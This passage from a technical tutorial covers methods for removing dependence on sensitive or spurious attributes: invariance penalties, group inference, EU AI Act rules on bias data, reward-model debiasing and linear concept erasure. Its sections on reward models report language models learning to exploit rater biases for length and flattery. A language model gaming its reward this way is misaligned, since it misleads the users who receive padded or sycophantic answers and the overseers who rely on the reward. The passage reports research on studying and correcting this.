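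Finding such a representation directly is difficult because every candidate requires solving a separate training problem for each environment. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w. If scaling the output up or down would improve predictions at one hospital, the gradient there is not zero.

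Risk extrapolation, which did poorly in the chest X-ray experiment, penalises the variance of the losses across environments. In the table, this variance is zero for the sign but not for sex. But if hospital B had blurrier scanners, even a model that made the best use of the lungs would make more errors there than at hospital A. The model would then be penalised, and it could lower the penalty by doing worse at hospital A.

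Neither method helps if all hospitals have the same skew, because sex is then as stable a predictor as the sign. Both penalties also approach zero when a network fits every training example with high confidence, whatever features it uses, because the loss and gradient in every environment approach zero.

The guarantee for invariant risk minimisation is limited too. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the main result covers linear models under certain conditions on the data and the training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a non-linear model that has a very small penalty and matches the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data, but matches the ordinarily trained model on other inputs. If the data from a new hospital are different enough, nearly all of its patients will be among those other inputs, and the model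 will do no better for them than ordinary training.

### Inferring the groups

If the hospital labels are also missing, a method can try to infer groups from the data. Environment inference, proposed by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel in 2021, first trains an ordinary model. It then divides the training examples into groups that maximise that model's invariance penalty, and uses an invariant method to train a second model on those groups. If the first model relies on sex, a good division puts ill women and healthy men in one group, and ill men and healthy women in the other. Sex then predicts the label in opposite ways in the two groups, so the second model learns to ignore it.

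But if the first, ordinary model relies on the lung sign, the same procedure splits patients by whether the sign was right, and the second model learns to ignore it. The method therefore works only if the first model relies more on the shortcut than on the sign.

The two-hospital example shows why no method can avoid such an assumption. In the pooled data, sex and the sign each match the diagnosis for 80% of patients and are independent of each other given the diagnosis. If the sign, instead of sex, had matched 90% of diagnoses at A and 70% at B, while sex had matched 80% at both, the pooled data would be exactly the same, but sex would be the stable signal. One can't tell which of the two to remove without hospital labels, recorded attributes or other outside information.

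Other methods without recorded groups concentrate on the examples that a model gets wrong. According to the 2025 survey of fairness with incomplete demographic data, most of these examples may not come from a disadvantaged group, which makes the methods sensitive to outliers. In the original bird data, waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the training images, so if 1% of the labels were wrong, there would be almost as many mislabelled images as waterbirds on land.

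### What EU law allows

EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems use these data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a.

The exception now also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these organisations, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The new article allows them to look for such bias but does not oblige them to. In every case, the processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

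- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example through pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
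- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

A patient's sex and age are not special categories of data, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to them, but X-rays are health data, which is a special category. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses it lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exception already applies so that providers can prepare.

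The deletion rule suits methods that need V only during training. It is harder to follow with the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, which need V for as long as the model is in use.

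## How are these penalties applied to language models and their reward models?

Researchers can penalise dependence on an attribute while training the reward model, which scores a language model's responses, or they can edit a finished model's representation to remove the attribute.

### What a reward model learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with raters, who compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score the response they prefer higher, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a final linear layer that turns its representation of the prompt and response into one number, r(X). For a preferred response X₁ and a rejected response X₂, the loss is

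−log σ(r(X₁) − r(X₂))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The label Y records which response the raters preferred.

Raters tend to favour long responses, which look more detailed, and may also favour flattery. The preferred response was the longer one in 66% of pairs in the conversations that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used to test a method called ODIN. A reward model can learn to score length, agreement or formatting instead of quality, and the language model then learns to exploit this. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style.

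### A separate score for length

ODIN gives the reward model two final layers, one for quality and one for length. Training applies the preference loss to the sum of their scores and adds

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a minibatch. Another penalty pushes the weights of the two layers towards being orthogonal. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality score.

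On test data, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy at picking the preferred response fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 and eight student raters also preferred the resulting language models to others with similar response lengths. But accuracy on the two kinds of pair suggests that much of the preference for length survived:

| Reward model | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
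|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

If 66% of pairs are of the first kind, the ordinary model picks the longer response in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, still more often than the raters did.

One possible explanation is that ODIN measures correlation across prompts, while raters compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words with rewards of 1 and 2, and a hard question has answers of 300 and 400 words with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5. The longer answer gets the higher reward for each question, yet the correlation across all four answers is zero. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt doesn't change the preference loss, so training can lower the penalty this way without raising that loss. The same is true of an MMD penalty that pools prompts.

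### An MMD penalty on the reward

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by V and minimise

preference loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of the MMD between their rewards

The formula applies the penalty to the reward, though their description also mentions the representation. They tested four biases, each with its own V:

- **Length.** The number of words or tokens in the response, divided into ranges.
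- **Sycophancy.** Whether the response begins with "Yes, you are right."
- **Concepts.** Whether a review mentions a topic such as food.
- **Discrimination.** Which of 60 demographic categories the text mentions.

The unconditional version compares all responses. The conditional version compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones, so it corresponds to equalised odds.

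For the sycophancy test, they added the phrase to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, all 50 sampled responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of test prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

This difference comes from the causal graph. Wang and colleagues derive the unconditional penalty from a graph in which V influences the raters' label, but in these data the label determined which responses got the phrase. As with the X-rays, the unconditional penalty therefore discourages even a reward that measures only correctness.

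For the concept test, they filtered reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular topic. The table averages their results over three topics per dataset. Accuracy is for reviews that don't mention the topic, and bias is the average size of the model's tilt towards positive or negative predictions when a review does mention it:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
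|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Accuracy | 69% | 97% | 98% |
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 74% | 88% | 61% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | Accuracy | 59% | 58% | 84% |
| Amazon | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three datasets, but on IMDB it made the classifier much less accurate. The unconditional penalty had the best discrimination score (lower is better), at 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 for an ordinary reward model. For length, both penalties gave better win rates at a given response length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger MMD penalties made the reward model rank shorter responses higher, which could mean the penalties overcorrected.

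### When length is part of quality

Neither an unconditional nor a conditional penalty is right if good content itself makes a response longer. Suppose half of all responses are thorough, and 80% of thorough responses and 20% of the others are long. Raters approve 90% of thorough responses and 10% of the others, whatever their length. The ideal reward is 1 for a thorough response and 0 otherwise. This reward averages 0.8 for long responses and 0.2 for short ones, so an unconditional penalty penalises it. Among approved responses, it averages 0.97 for long ones and 0.69 for short ones, so a conditional penalty also penalises it, but less.

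The association between length and approval is therefore not purely spurious, and removing it completely means ignoring some thoroughness. *BiasReducer* (2026) partly addresses this by choosing, for each dataset, which attributes a trained reward model should depend on less, but it still needs a way to tell padding from detail.

### Training the language model changes the population

Even a penalty that works on the raters' data may fail later, because reinforcement learning makes the language model produce different responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model with a length penalty of up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. Its average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence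 and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

This experiment applies a fixed penalty to length, so it is harsher than removing a correlation. A published correction that estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts the trend is closer to the methods above. In a test on one set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original bias, whichever direction that had run. On maths problems, all five favoured longer responses. As in the ODIN example, the pooled correlations differed from those within prompts.

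They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can establish whether a correction succeeded, shifted the bias to another attribute or went too far, even if the true reward is known. The same corrected reward model can have any of these effects, depending on which language model is trained with it. Checking a correction therefore requires training a language model or selecting responses with the corrected reward, then measuring quality and other attributes, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with all of this evidence.

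A newer method, CausalRM, doesn't require anyone to name V. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the representation into two blocks and compute the reward from the first. An adversary tries to predict the raters' preference from the second, and gradient reversal removes that information. The table gives accuracy at picking the preferred response on benchmarks other than the training data. In the dialogue test, a stock opening phrase had been a shortcut in training:

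| Reward model | Maths | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 83.2% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 83.6% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 61.2% |

CausalRM's average reward also varied least with length. However, its adversary removes information about Y from the unused block, and nothing directly penalises information about length in the block that determines the reward. The adversary therefore isn't a dependence penalty on V, and CausalRM's success on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee that its reward is independent of length.

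### Linear concept erasure

Concept erasure edits a representation after training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies it to reward models by deleting the direction in φ that encodes length. Afterwards, the average correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt was below 0.09 in absolute value for all five models. In Lamparth and colleagues' re-test, the edit improved the true reward for four of five models. Concept erasure suits biases that are close to linear, such as length, but not more complex ones.

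The theory comes from *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), which proves that three conditions are equivalent:

- Every number in φ has zero covariance with V.
- φ has the same average in every group.
- No linear classifier predicts V from φ with a lower average loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss.

The first two are equivalent by the covariance formula given earlier. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's average, so if the groups' averages coincide, the classifier cannot have a lower loss than the best constant prediction. If the averages differ, adding a small weight along their difference lowers the cross-entropy below that of the best constant prediction.

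The theorem is about loss, not accuracy. In the earlier example, a number was −1 or +1 for women and −2 or +2 for men. A linear rule that calls everyone above 1.5 a man is right 75% of the time, but logistic regression doesn't find it because it minimises loss rather than the number of errors.

Among all linear edits that make the covariance zero, LEACE makes the one with the smallest average squared change. If V has two values and φ averages zero, the edit is

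φ′ = φ − c × (cᵀΣ⁻¹φ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where c is the covariance of φ with V and Σ is the covariance matrix of φ.

Suppose φ has two numbers. The second is 1 for patients with pneumonia and −1 for healthy ones. The first is the same number plus 1 for women or minus 1 for men. If all four kinds of patient are equally common, c = (0.5, 0), and LEACE replaces the first number with its best linear prediction from the second:

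| Patient | Original | After LEACE | First number set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill woman | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Healthy woman | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Ill man | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Healthy man | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both edits remove sex, but LEACE's average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting the first number to zero.

Iterative nullspace projection, a method that predates LEACE, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it uses. When Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of this method deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. They also applied LEACE to every layer of larger language models. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits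 per byte, while deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69.

### What remains after linear erasure

Non-linear classifiers can still recover most attributes after LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models for 85 pairs of labels and attributes in CelebA. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54–0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

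Some methods still aim for full independence. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that earlier kernel methods stop only classifiers that are linear in a particular set of features. Obliviator instead trains an encoder to reduce the HSIC between its output and V while keeping information about the task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that the attribute becomes harder to recover as the edit keeps fewer dimensions, which also leaves less room for other information.

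Linear erasure also doesn't ensure equal error rates. In a test on short biographies, Belrose and colleagues used BERT's representation to predict each person's profession. LEACE reduced the gap in true positive rates between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the profession classifier on the edited representation raised it to 0.158. LEACE targets a linear form of demographic parity, which doesn't necessarily reduce the gap in true positive rates.

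### Erasing an attribute associated with the label

In the two-number example, disease and sex were unrelated. Now suppose that 90% of women and 10% of men are ill. The same formula gives a different edit:

| Patient | Share of patients | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Ill woman | 45% | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Healthy woman | 5% | (−1.8, −1.8) |
| Ill man | 5% | (1.8, 1.8) |
| Healthy man | 45% | (−0.2, −0.2) |

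Both sexes now average zero, as LEACE guarantees. But ill women and healthy men, who make up 90% of patients, are almost indistinguishable, and anyone who also knows a patient's diagnosis can determine their sex exactly.

This is the familiar conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds. He and colleagues prove that the conflict applies even to averages, as long as the average representation differs between ill and healthy patients. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLINCE, which also requires φ to keep its covariance with Y. In this example, SPLINCE multiplies the remaining differences by a constant and leaves their order and proportions unchanged.

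TC-LEACE, the method from He and colleagues, makes the averages equal within each diagnosis. Here it gives every ill patient (1.8, 1) and every healthy one (−1.8, −1), so sex is predictable only through the diagnosis. Fitting the edit requires sex and diagnosis labels, but it can then be applied to new patients without them.

They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as Y and a chest tube, a common treatment for it, as V. The table gives AUROCs:

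| Target | Classifier | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung | Neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, given the diagnosis | Better of the two | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost, without revealing more about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Neither method stopped non-linear classifiers from detecting the tube. On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes were weakly associated, TC-LEACE's advantage was not statistically significant overall.

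In terms of the shared objective, the methods make these choices:

| Method | Attribute V | Applied to | Given | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Length | Quality score | Nothing | Correlation |
| Wang and colleagues, unconditional | One of four biases | Reward | Nothing | MMD |
| Wang and colleagues, conditional | One of four biases | Reward | Raters' preference | MMD |
| LEACE and SPLINCE | Any labelled attribute | Representation | Nothing | Covariance |
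| TC-LEACE | Any labelled attribute | Representation | Label | Covariance |
| Obliviator | Any labelled attribute | Representation | Nothing | HSIC |

All of these methods measure dependence in the observed data, without reweighting it. The linear erasure methods use an exact constraint instead of a penalty, and LEACE minimises the size of the edit instead of the prediction loss.

### The limit of perfect erasure

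*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that an edited representation fully independent of V can keep at most H(φ | V) of information, which is the uncertainty about the original representation φ that remains once V is known. The proof assumes that φ takes finitely many values and that no value occurs in more than one group.

In the balanced example, φ contains 2 bits and the limit is 1 bit, which LEACE reaches by keeping only the diagnosis. In the skewed example, φ contains 1.47 bits and the limit is 0.47 bits. One edit reaches this limit by giving ill women and healthy men one code, and healthy women and ill men another. The code is independent of sex because 90% of patients of each sex have the first code. But half of the patients with each code are ill, so this edit keeps as much of φ as possible and still contains no information about the disease.
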